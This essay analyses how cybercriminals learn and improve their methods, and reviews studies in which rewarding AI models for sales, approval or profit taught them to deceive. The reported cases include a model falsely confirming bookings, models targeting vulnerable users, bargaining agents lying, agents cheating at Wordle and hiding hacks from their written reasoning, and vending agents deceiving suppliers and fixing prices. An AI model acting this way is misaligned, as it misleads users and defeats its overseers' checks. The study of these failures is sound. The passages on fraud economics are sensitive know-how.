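The sceptics' picture of isolated people with little money and poor information does not explain how cybercriminals have built an industry with specialised coders, managers and money launderers. Cybercriminals are often anonymous, have good reason to expect dishonesty from one another and cannot take disputes to court, so one would expect them to work alone or in tiny groups. The Oxford sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus puts this puzzle at the centre of his research in *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025). Over seven years he interviewed almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals during fieldwork in 20 countries, and also studied court documents and forum archives.

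Lusthaus answers that forums made reputation and punishment work among strangers. In the 1990s criminals met mainly in chat channels that kept no record, so a newcomer could not look up how a seller had treated earlier customers. Around 2000, forums that stored every post began to replace these channels. Buyers could leave reviews, existing members could vouch for new ones, and administrators could ban cheats. He compares this to the fairs of medieval Champagne, where, according to some historians, private judges kept records of how merchants had behaved.

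The system worked imperfectly even at Darkode, an elite forum that police later closed. Its administrators took part in almost 80% of the disputes members brought against one another. They banned the accused in 12.5% of disputes and suspended them in 1.2%, and the accused had to compensate the other side in 9.4%. The remaining 76.9% had none of these outcomes, and many ended without a resolution. Lusthaus warns against reading this as failure, because some of the accused may have been innocent, some punishments may have happened in private, and legitimate courts also leave many disputes unresolved.

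These findings weaken the claim that information travels badly in the underground, though less than they first appear to. Reviews mostly record whether a seller delivered what the buyer paid for, and seldom show how much money the buyer then made with it. A forum can have years of records about cheats and still have no reliable comparison of two scams. Reviews still guide later purchases, so sellers whose products work should take customers from those whose products don't, which selects for reliability even if nobody invents anything.

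Police operations later damaged this trust. An undercover FBI agent became an administrator of DarkMarket, a leading English-language marketplace, and many arrests followed. According to Lusthaus, experienced offenders then withdrew into smaller, closed groups. Researchers who read open forums may therefore miss some of the most capable criminals and anything they have invented. But secrecy also slows copying, because a method known to ten people in a private chat does little for other criminals until one of the ten sells or leaks it.

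Some of the disagreement comes from studying different people. Lusthaus interviewed both elite and minor offenders, and reports that organisers in Eastern Europe recruit from the same pool as technology firms, including people with advanced degrees. Hughes and colleagues look mainly at the lower end of the trade.

*Evolutionary fraud* also gives organisation a bigger role and describes the trade as adaptive. It sorts scam operations into five types, from lone actors to very large enterprises. According to the University of Portsmouth's *From demons to mega behemoths*, the researchers examined public cases and built a database of 97 fraudsters from Nigeria, Ghana and India. A large enterprise could use its other income to pay for the slow start in the invented example. But a typology of organisations shows how scammers divide their work, and it would take a comparison over time to show that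 their scams had become more successful.

### Can a population learn without inventing?

Criminals who invent little can still learn. In the earlier newsletter example, shops only copied the better of two existing newsletters, which had success rates of 2% and 3%, yet the average success rate rose every round.

The selection rule also gives the size of the gain in each round:

rise in the average = variance of the success rates ÷ average success rate

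where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. To see why, multiply each version's success rate by its new share and add up the results. The new average equals the average of the squared success rates divided by the old average, and subtracting the old average leaves the variance divided by the old average.

At the start, both newsletters are half a percentage point from the mean of 2.5%, so the variance is 0.25. Dividing the variance by the mean gives a rise of 0.10 points, to 2.6%. In the next round the variance is 0.24, and the rise is 0.24 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.09 points.

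Copying therefore uses up the variation it depends on. As the better newsletter takes over, the variance falls towards zero and the average levels off just below 3%, even if a much better newsletter is possible. This supports the sceptics' point about early successes, because a population of pure imitators can improve quickly for a while and then stop improving for years.

Criminals can also take new variation from legitimate industry and security research. Collier and Clayton note that when researchers publish a flaw that is widespread and trivial to exploit, as happened with the Log4j logging software in 2021, attackers may hit large numbers of systems within hours. They also give a digital example of Ekblom's pioneers, in which someone published the source code of Mirai, a program for building botnets, on a hacking forum and made building them much easier for everyone else. Beginners now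 routinely do things that took expertise and persistence ten or twenty years ago. Because the knowledge is in the tools, offenders as a group can do more even though the typical offender may understand less than before.

How much such a population improves also depends on what people copy. The formula assumes that they copy success, but buyers in criminal markets often cannot see it. Collier and Clayton describe toolmakers who present trivial changes as new attacks, hold flash sales and decorate their programs with skulls. If buyers choose tools by their advertising, selection will mostly improve the advertising.

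Some of the limits on criminals would be weaker for AI agents. Software does not get bored, and an agent's owner can save a useful lesson before shutting the agent down. But agents could still lack the money to cover early losses. An agent whose owner judges it by each week's takings would tend to drop the new scheme in the invented example, as a poor gang would. With a month's budget for losses, it might keep the scheme long enough to find that it pays better.

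## The case that rewards for results teach AI systems to deceive

The third view is that the reward itself can teach deception, and it does not depend on whether criminals learn well or badly. If a training score records only whether a customer bought something or a user was pleased, a false statement that leads to a purchase scores as well as a true one, and scores higher if it leads to more purchases.

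Most of the evidence comes from experiments on models already trained to behave well. Researchers train a copy further on a score that rewards results and compare it with the original.

### Users who reward a false answer

The simplest such score is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used these ratings to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with other language models simulating the users. The conversations began from 128,000 different openings and covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky choices and politics. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

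The booking task shows the mechanism most clearly. The assistant's booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and they tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had gone through. In other conversations it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Some form of harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training.

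At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for people seeking help with a personal problem. Williams and colleagues therefore reran that task so that only 2% of users would reward encouragement of a harmful plan. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the others appropriate advice.

Even so small a group can affect what a model learns. Suppose 2 users in 100 reward encouragement and 98 reward sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 good ratings, and one that gives everyone encouragement gets 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each what it rewards and get all 100, so training continues to push it towards telling them apart. The newsletters in the earlier example could not be tailored this way because every reader received the same text.

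The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so average scores did not reveal its harmful behaviour. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in Google's Gemma 2 models, including a larger one with 27 billion weights.

The obvious weakness is that the model harmed simulated users whom the researchers had designed to reward harm. Williams and colleagues reply that a trial with real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful, and that their conclusion requires only a small minority of such users to exist. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real people's ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct. OpenAI later released a GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' ratings, that flattered users, a milder form of the same problem.

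### Competing for buyers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced approval with competition. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each item, and twenty simulated people with different biographies each chose the one they preferred.

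El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning kept the version that most of the audience preferred, trained the model to produce more like it, and discarded the loser. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict what each audience member had thought of the two versions. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared the messages with the source material and flagged false or misleading claims. These are the results for text feedback, on items the models had not seen in training:

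| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

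False claims increased in five of the six rows. El and Zou call this pattern Moloch's Bargain, meaning that models compete more successfully but behave worse. They report that it appeared even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful.

The effect sizes need careful reading because El and Zou mostly report relative changes. The rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, for example, is reported as a 188.6% increase. Llama's share of deceptive sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand, while three separate checks of the untrained model ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. Under rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with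 almost no gain in sales.

The false claims probably didn't win the customers, either. El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama and one from the original, and people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can produce text that persuades real people. But fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches contained a false claim, so most of its lead of about twelve points over the original probably came from better writing.

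El and Zou's examples suggest another way the false claims might have arisen. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78. The two extra deaths are unlikely to have attracted any readers. A plausible explanation is that audiences reward concrete detail, and a model that learns to supply detail will invent some of it when the score does not penalize errors.

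El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The gains in win rate persisted. Misrepresentation in sales again rose, by 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. They conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the kind of harm.

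### Bargaining for money

Money is a purer score than popularity. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, simulated haggling over groceries. In one example, a buyer can get a kilogram of rice elsewhere for $2 and a seller can sell it elsewhere for $1, so any price in between benefits both. In each round the agents exchange messages and name prices, and they trade once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's demand. In some games one agent knows the other's limit as well as its own. A separate model graded the informed agent's honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for openness even against its own interest. A score of 2 meant it withheld information without lying.

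Five models without any special training scored between about 1.0 and 1.3 when they held the extra information, so they were already misleading. But the uninformed agent still got the better price, mainly because it opened with a tougher offer and the informed agent conceded more.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with profit as its only reward. The trained buyer pushed the price down by 45% of the gap between the two limits, or 45 cents in the rice example. Trained sellers pushed it up by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the training method, and the larger shift took the average price above the most the buyer should have paid. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. The model was not rewarded for deception, and the training penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Honesty also fell at three higher price levels, according to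 two different grading models.

To test how much the messages mattered, Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed them and left only the prices. The trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller still got a higher price, but its share of completed deals fell from 63% to 2.5%. The messages therefore helped both agents, although the test does not separate the effect of false statements from that of other kinds of persuasion.

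The experiment used a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each game was separate, so a buyer who overpaid could not remember the seller, warn anyone else or refuse to deal with the seller again.

### Attempts that found less

Other experiments suggest that a reward for profit does not reliably produce more lying. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers trained a model for 50 steps on a reward that favoured business results. Its rate of deception rose by only two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Fifty steps is a short run, so longer training might have had a clearer effect.

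*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) offers a reason why results could differ. Agents trained in simulated markets learned the behaviour that their rivals' actions rewarded, but only if they already tried it readily. The selection rule has the same limit, since a version that nobody has written cannot spread. A model that never tries lying cannot learn that lying is rewarded, but most current models do try it. In the simulated auctions of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived by default. When GPT-5 was explicitly allowed to deceive, it packed more deception into its bids but did not win more. One group of strong models won 80% of multi-turn contests when the rules did not mention deception and 66% when the rules allowed it. If heavy lying wins less often than moderate lying, a reward for winning should at some point stop encouraging more lying.

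### Reward hacking without retraining

All the training experiments changed the models' weights. An agent can also drift towards a bad solution while its weights stay fixed, because it sees the result of each attempt before making the next. Suppose an agent posts an advertisement, sees how many people clicked, and rewrites it to get more clicks. After several rounds, the text may be misleading.

Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code-writing models, traces the idea to work published in 2024 by Pan and colleagues and by McKee-Reid and colleagues. In this account, the model repeatedly improves its output in response to vague or faulty feedback, and so moves away from the behaviour it originally learned in training. In *COBALT*'s experiments, even recent models often changed their programs to satisfy incorrect test cases. Training on deliberately flawed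 examples reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Memory can make such a habit last. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested agents on ten consecutive games of Wordle in which they kept their memory between games and could cheat by finding the hidden answer. Two of the five models never cheated. The other three often found the trick only after several wins and losses, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. This is deployed learning on a small scale, since an accidental discovery in one game changed how the agent played the next. Agents can also copy such tricks from one another, which *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examines in agents that write software. Some of the submitted programs contained a trick that the model's written reasoning left out or described as legitimate, so a developer who read only the reasoning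 could miss it.

### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* (2025), the best-known test of AI agents in pursuit of profit, originally to find out whether a model could run a simple business over a long period without losing track. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. Epoch AI's independent description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, notes that some of the suppliers are adversarial. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location.

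Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports September results in which GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. None of the three colluded with competitors, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and disputed terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

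Earlier versions of Claude show no steady trend towards dishonesty. According to the business magazine Inc., Opus 4.6 ended its year with about $8,017 after colluding on prices and lying to customers about refunds. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a later model that fixed prices less often, gave up the other tactics and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned in the next model examined. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and in other business simulations it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs. These models differ in many other ways, so the sequence cannot show that honesty lowers earnings.

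A larger analysis found no such trade-off. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails that agents running on 13 models exchanged in 20 simulated years of the Arena. They classified 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a proposal to collude or a threat. A model's business performance did not predict how often it sent such emails. An agent's odds of sending one were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the other party, and 1.58 times as high when its stock was low.

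False factual claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails, and many of them look more like carelessness than fraud. Agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their own bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read the records within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues also checked summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of intent, and found them in 33 of 218 misaligned emails, mostly proposals to collude, but in none of the false factual claims. However, the summaries may omit some of the reasoning, and the reasoning for another 69 emails that looked harmless showed deliberate misrepresentation.

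These tests bear less directly on the third view than the training experiments do, because profits in the simulation do not change the models' weights. They show how a finished model behaves when told to make money, and the instructions can be severe. *Andon Labs*, a digest of testing that Anthropic commissioned for its Mythos Preview model, reports that the prompt included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little. An agent could still learn to deceive from its own experience during the year, but Li and colleagues found that the odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days, which would leave them at roughly a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year.

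Real business has so far given such agents little to learn from. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had AI agents compete for profit with businesses they devised themselves. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three leading models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all fifteen lost money. The best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales and lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent so little. A reward for profit can hardly favour dishonest selling over honest selling if neither produces sales. The rules also required easy refunds and banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, which removed some of the ways dishonesty might have been profitable.

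### The missing cost of getting caught

The simulated shoppers in *Moloch's Bargain* never received the product, so they could not discover that the silicone case was made of something else, return it or leave a bad review. Suppose an honest pitch sells to 50 of every 100 readers and a false one sells to 56, with a profit of $10 per sale. The false pitch brings in an extra $60. If each complaint costs the seller $15 in refunds and postage, four complaints cancel that gain. But training a system only on sales would still favor the false pitch even if all 56 buyers complained.

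El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims, and they list training on real human feedback as future work. They also argue that AI models may soon do much of people's shopping, which would make a simulated customer closely resemble a real one. That would make their audience more realistic, but invented claims would still go unpunished, because a shopping agent that reads only the pitch cannot tell what the case is made of.

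A marketplace operator could discourage deception by penalising the reputations of AI sellers that mislead customers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies such penalties and argues that research has concentrated on diagnosing or altering dishonest models, while neglecting the incentives that a marketplace controls. These penalties depend on somebody noticing the deception. A customer can see that a product is the wrong colour when it arrives, but may never learn that a health supplement does nothing. A reward for sales is therefore most likely to favour deception when the harm is delayed or hidden, even in a market with reviews and refunds.

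Developers can also penalise deception directly, with mixed results. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, training aimed at honesty made the model lie less often. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a pricing test in which agents told to maximise profit earned a measured gain of 0.20 on average, though this varied widely (±0.16). Agents also told to avoid collusion earned no gain. El and Zou's instructions to be truthful worked less well, perhaps because further training on the audience's choices weakened their influence.

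Williams and colleagues tried to repair their models and often failed. They mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data in some runs. The harmful behaviour barely declined, but the models scored better on safety tests, which could falsely reassure developers. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming false successes but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to recognise. Because a filter removes only the deception it can detect, training then favours the kinds it misses.

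### How close this comes to fraud

A fraudster's takings do not show whether the victim understood the deal, just as a count of sales in these experiments does not show whether the pitch was true. If anything, the experimental rewards leave out more, because a fraudster at least has to consider arrest, a frozen account or a ban from a forum, whereas the trained sellers in *Used Car Salesbots?* faced no penalty for misleading a buyer.

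A phishing page earns money only if somebody believes that it belongs to the bank, so feedback can only select among deceptive pages. But a sales agent can make money honestly. In El and Zou's experiments, most of the improvement probably came from legitimate persuasion, and false claims remained a small share of the output. Feedback on sales can therefore improve an honest seller a good deal before it produces a dishonest one, particularly if somebody checks the claims.

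The closest match to fraud is the model that Williams and colleagues trained on users of whom 2% were vulnerable. It treated most people well and reserved its harmful advice for the few who would reward it, though its designers had not told it to look for them. A fraudster similarly profits from the few people who reply to a mass mailing. An honest developer who finds such a model has a reason to withdraw it and change the scoring, as Cursor did when its coding model began to game its training, but a criminal has a reason to keep it and sell copies.

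## Do criminals measure what works?

A tool that displays results is the weakest evidence that criminals measure what works. Evidence that operators look at the results is stronger, and evidence that they change their methods in response is stronger still. The strongest evidence would be a true A/B test.

A seller's list of features proves only that a tool can display results. Customers can pay for a dashboard like Tycoon 2FA's, or for the AI features some newer phishing services advertise, and hardly use them.

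There is good evidence that criminal systems collect results, and some evidence that operators react to them. The main measurement studies of spam, phishing and fake antivirus software document no A/B tests. They don't rule out that criminals run such tests, because researchers usually observe traffic or payments rather than the decisions behind them, and most of the data is from 2007 to 2019.

### What a spammer could know about sales

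The most detailed figures come from Storm, a botnet that was among the largest sources of spam in 2007. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) ran eight of the relay machines that carried orders from Storm's operators to the infected computers. They altered some of the orders so that the links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. One copied a site that sold pharmaceuticals, and the other two copied pages that spread Storm itself, disguised as a greeting card or an April Fool's joke.

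| | Pharmacy | Greeting card | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

The 28 attempted purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues estimate that they intercepted about 1.5% of the botnet, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day. They warn strongly against applying these rates to other campaigns.

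Each computer infected by Storm reported which addresses had accepted its messages and why delivery to the others had failed, and relays passed these reports to the operators' servers. But delivery is a poor measure of sales, since only about one accepted message in three million led to an attempted purchase. An operator who chose messages by delivery rate would favour the ones that got past the filters, whether or not they sold anything.

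Somebody probably counted sales as well. Kanich and colleagues thought the pharmacy spam was advertising an affiliate programme, which pays a commission on each sale and so has to record who brought in the customer. They also suspected that Storm's operators were sending this spam for their own profit, because an outside customer paying the going rate of a little under $80 per million messages would have spent more than $25,000 to produce less than $3,000 in sales. They inferred that margins might be thin enough to make spammers sensitive to the details of a campaign. Thin margins would give spammers a motive to measure their results, but they aren't evidence that spammers did so.

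A small spammer could have learned little from sales this rare. If a spammer had sent two equally good versions to comparable halves of the list and made 28 sales in total, chance alone would have produced a split of 19 to 9, or a more uneven one, about 9% of the time. If the 1.5% estimate is right, the whole botnet made roughly 1,870 sales in the same period, and a real difference of 10% between two versions would begin to be detectable. So mainly large operations could measure what worked, although beginners could still copy them.

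The April Fool malware lure persuaded about 50% more people per message sent than the other lure, but the two went out at different times. It may have worked better because of the date, or because filters happened to be weaker that week. An A/B test would have ruled out such explanations by sending both versions at once.

### How Storm's operators ran their campaigns

For a companion study, *Spamcraft* (2009), Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues collected the instructions that Storm gave its infected computers and identified 188 separate runs of spam. Nine of these went to at most a tenth as many addresses as any of the others. The researchers believe these nine were tests of whether messages would get through spam filters. All nine also used a numbered channel that the operators used for nothing else.

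These tiny runs are good evidence that Storm's operators deliberately tested their messages. But the operators were apparently testing how software would react, and they could not have learned much about what people would buy. At the pharmacy campaign's rate of one sale in 12.4 million messages, a small run would almost always have produced no sales.

The text meant for human readers seldom changed. The pharmacy campaign used ten distinct message bodies in 241 days, and the campaigns that spread Storm itself used twenty in about the same time. Individual messages varied more, because the software filled in subject lines and other phrases at random from long lists.

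Because the phrases varied at random, the operators could have compared them fairly by recording which phrase each recipient saw and which recipients bought something. The delivery reports that Kanich and colleagues describe contained addresses and error codes, but not the wording. Kreibich and colleagues interpret the variation as a way of confusing filters.

Some of the errors suggest that nobody was watching very closely. On 21 different days between November 2007 and February 2008, the researchers received a total of 670 lists that contained a server's error message instead of the pharmacy's web addresses. Storm also collected anything on an infected computer that looked like an email address, including some file names, and about 0.6% of the addresses it targeted could not have been real. Sending to useless addresses cost almost nothing, so the operators had little reason to remove them.

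The spam operators paid more attention to being blocked. Websites advertised in the pharmacy spam appeared on a public blacklist an average of 18 minutes after their first use, and the operators generally abandoned them soon afterwards. At the start of 2008 the operators also changed how they registered and used web addresses. This looks like a response to results, though they may partly have been following a schedule, since half the addresses were already on the blacklist when the researchers first saw them in use.

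Storm's operators seem to have learned more from spam filters than from customers, because filter results came quickly and often, while customer responses were rare and hard to interpret. Kreibich and colleagues concluded that spammers could operate on an enormous scale without very sophisticated methods.

### Refunds that followed complaints

Sellers of fake antivirus software are the clearest public example of criminals changing their methods because of a result. Their programs report infections that don't exist, and the sellers charge the computer's owner to remove them. A buyer who realises this can ask the card company to reverse the payment (a chargeback). A seller with too many chargebacks can lose the ability to accept card payments.

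In *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software*, Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues (2011) examined records from servers behind three fake antivirus businesses. When chargebacks rose over a short period, the sellers granted more refunds. A refund loses the income from one sale but removes that customer's reason to complain to the card company, which protects the other sales.

The pattern alone is not conclusive, because a wave of angry customers could push up both refunds and chargebacks without anyone at the business watching the figures. Stone-Gross and colleagues used an economic model to argue that the sellers were monitoring chargebacks. The sellers' spending also suggests this. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Follow the Money*, Stone-Gross describes a seller that paid $6,000 to $7,000 a month for technical support, which was cheaper than dealing with chargebacks and refunds. According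 to the magazine, fewer than 10% of buyers ever started a chargeback, so these businesses were spending money to placate a small minority.

This loop worked like a thermostat, with the sellers relaxing or tightening their refund policy to keep complaints at a tolerable level. This could work for years without making the software any more convincing. It kept the fraud in business, which matters a great deal to the victims, but it is a much simpler kind of learning than discovering a better fraud.

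### A phishing attack from first visit to theft

Phishing gives its operators quicker feedback than spam because a captured login arrives at once, though the money takes longer. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest et al., 2020) tracked attacks on the customers of one large financial company from October 2018 to September 2019. Many phishing pages load images from the real company's website or send victims there afterwards, so the company's servers record part of the traffic. The data covered 404,628 phishing URLs and about 39% of the phishing hosts known to target the company.

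On average, someone other than a victim first visited the page 9 hours and 42 minutes before security systems detected it. The first victim arrived about an hour later. By detection, 63% of the victims had already visited, and the rest followed over about the next 12 hours. A typical attack therefore lasted about 21 hours.

Oest and colleagues think the earliest visitors were usually the attackers, testing their own pages. The visits came disproportionately from countries associated with cybercrime and did not match where the company's customers lived. If they are right, this is evidence that attackers check their work, but only whether the page loads and functions, since no victim had yet responded to it.

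To identify victims, the researchers looked for browsers that had previously visited the real company's site. Of the customers they recognised, 7.42% later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after visiting the phishing page. By then the typical attack had been over for days, so the money it made could influence only later attacks. An attacker who wanted to adjust a page while it was running would have had to rely on visits and captured logins, which only roughly predict how much money an attack will make.

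The most successful 5% of attacks drew 78% of the visits from recognised customers, and the top 10% drew 89%. The largest campaign by this measure lasted 259 days.

Such differences are what selection works on, but these are almost too large to be differences in quality. In the top 5%, the average attack drew about 15.6 times as many visits as the overall mean, while the average attack in the remaining 95% drew about 0.23 times the mean. If criminals copied attacks in proportion to their visits, and each copy did as well as the original, the new average would be at least

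5% × 15.6² + 95% × 0.23² ≈ 12 times the old one

after a single round. A twelvefold improvement with each round of copying is not believable. Much of the advantage must come from things that a copy does not carry with it, such as the number of messages sent, a good list of addresses, persistence or luck. Oest and colleagues counted visits to each attack, not visits per message, and they did not examine how the lures differed.

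Quality probably mattered as well. Oest and colleagues found that the most successful sites were considerably more elaborate than a simple login form. In the last three months of the study, visits rose sharply, far more than the number of phishing addresses, which they attribute to the effectiveness and spread of such sites. That would fit the view of criminal markets as an evolving population. But the researchers did not trace who had copied whom, or examine whether anyone had chosen the elaborate sites because of their results.

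While the researchers were reporting large attacks to the services that block phishing pages, the attackers put new copies of the pages at other addresses, often before the old ones had been blocked. Like Storm's changes of web address, this could be a response to each block or a routine the attackers followed regardless.

### When more replies mean less money

A criminal who measures carefully can still measure the wrong thing. In an advance-fee fraud, the criminal promises the victim a large sum, then asks for fees to release it. The best-known version claims to come from Nigeria, and its story is so familiar and implausible that most people delete the message at once. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that this can help the criminal.

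Scam messages cost almost nothing to send, but corresponding with each person who replies takes the criminal's time. Most people who reply to a believable story will become suspicious before they pay. An absurd story discourages them from replying. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) explains that the people most susceptible to the fraud select themselves by replying.

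Suppose each reply costs the criminal $20 in work and each victim who pays brings in $2,000. A believable story attracts 1,000 replies and 5 of those people pay, so the criminal spends $20,000, takes in $10,000 and ends up $10,000 behind. An absurd story attracts only 50 replies and 3 of those people pay, so the criminal spends $1,000, takes in $6,000 and makes $5,000. A criminal who compared the stories by replies, or even by paying victims, would choose the believable one and lose money.

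Herley's general version treats the criminal's problem as one of classification, like a medical test that must find the few sick people among many healthy ones. In simplified notation,

profit = *N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*]

where *N* is the number of people the criminal could pursue and *d* is the share who would eventually pay. The criminal pursues a share *t* of these payers and a share *f* of everyone else, gains *G* from each payer and wastes *C* on each of the others. It pays to pursue a further group of people only if the gain from the payers in it exceeds the cost of the rest. When *G* is nine times *C*, the group must contain more than one payer for every nine others.

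The calculation becomes much less favourable as payers become rarer. Herley gives an example in which the criminal can tell payers from non-payers fairly well and *G* is nine times *C*. If 10% of people would pay, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of them. If only 1% would pay, it reaches 34% of them, because a wider search would waste too much effort on people who wouldn't pay. A 10-fold drop in potential victims therefore leads to about a 24-fold drop in actual victims.

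To use this strategy, a criminal has to know roughly how many people would pay and how to recognise them. Herley doubts that most can find out. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20. After 1,000 attempts, the criminal has spent $20,000 and has a 37% chance of having found no victim. A criminal who has found none can't tell whether the scheme is bad or just unlucky. Learning to recognise payers might take hundreds of examples, and criminals have little reason to share their records with competitors. An operation that lives on its weekly takings will therefore often run out of money before it has learned anything reliable.

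Herley's argument is theoretical and does not show that anyone chose the Nigerian story to filter replies. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted how often such messages appear but had no data on which ones succeed. Newcomers may use the story simply because it is cheap and has worked before, while better-equipped criminals earn more with other stories. The two explanations are compatible. Beginners could copy the story out of habit, and those whose version happened to put off doubtful readers could last longer in the trade, without any of them intending to filter replies.

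### An experiment with paid writers

Researchers can rarely watch criminals write, so in *Creative Persuasion*, Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018) paid 105 people to play criminals and write a series of phishing messages. In a second phase, 340 other people sorted through an inbox that mixed these messages with ordinary ones.

The experiment provides little evidence that reward improved the writing. According to the supplement to *Creative Persuasion*, between 6 and 21 participants received the high-value reward in each of the eight trials, and 12 never received it. The total was 90 high-value rewards, fewer than one per participant. A writer who had been rewarded once had almost nothing to compare that reward with. The 340 readers saw the messages only after the writers had finished, so their reactions could not have guided the next draft.

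Writers who kept to particular strategies throughout did better overall than those who tried something different each time. This could mean that practice with one approach helps, or that some people started with a good approach and saw no reason to change it. Either way, the result fits the sceptics' view that sticking with a familiar method can be more profitable than experimenting. Real fraudsters, though, have longer to experiment and can see who responds.

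### When the advertising platform does the learning

A fraudster who buys online advertisements can benefit from the platform's measurements without making any of his own. The platform predicts which users are likely to respond to an advertisement, shows it to them, and revises its predictions according to who clicks. It can improve the audience for a fraudulent advertisement in the same way as for an honest one until somebody recognises the fraud.

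Suppose a platform shows a fake investment offer to 10,000 people and 20 of them click. Fifteen of the clicks come from a group of 2,000 people with similar habits, who click at a rate of 0.75%, compared with about 0.06% for everyone else. The platform then directs the offer to people like them, and the next 10,000 showings produce about 75 clicks. The fraudster has not changed the offer and does not need to know what the group has in common. Unlike in the newsletter example, selection changes who receives the message rather than which message they receive.

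Using an advertising platform gets around the shortage of data that Herley described. One fraudster sees too few victims to learn to recognise them, but a platform learns from responses to many advertisers, most of them honest. The resulting system can resemble the model that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to pick out the 2% of users who would reward harmful advice.

Like replies, clicks are still an imperfect guide, because curious people who click and never pay can cost the fraudster money. An advertiser can often report purchases back to the platform, which then looks for people likely to buy. In that data, a payment to a fraudster looks the same as any other sale.

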